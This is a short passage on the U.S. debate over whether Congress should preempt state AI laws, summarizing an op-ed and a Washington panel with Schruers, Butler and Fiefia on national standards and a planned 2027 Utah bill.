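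Some people now want Congress to take over from the states in order to regulate AI more. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) call for Congress, rather than the states, to act decisively to control a technology central to national security. Free-market writers had made the same point about national security against California's bills.

On 1 December Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers, the head of the computer industry's trade group, debated preemption in Washington. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers wanted one national standard and Butler wanted a federal law as strong as the best state laws. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers doubted that whatever passed would be comprehensive. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his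 bill in the Utah legislature in 2027.
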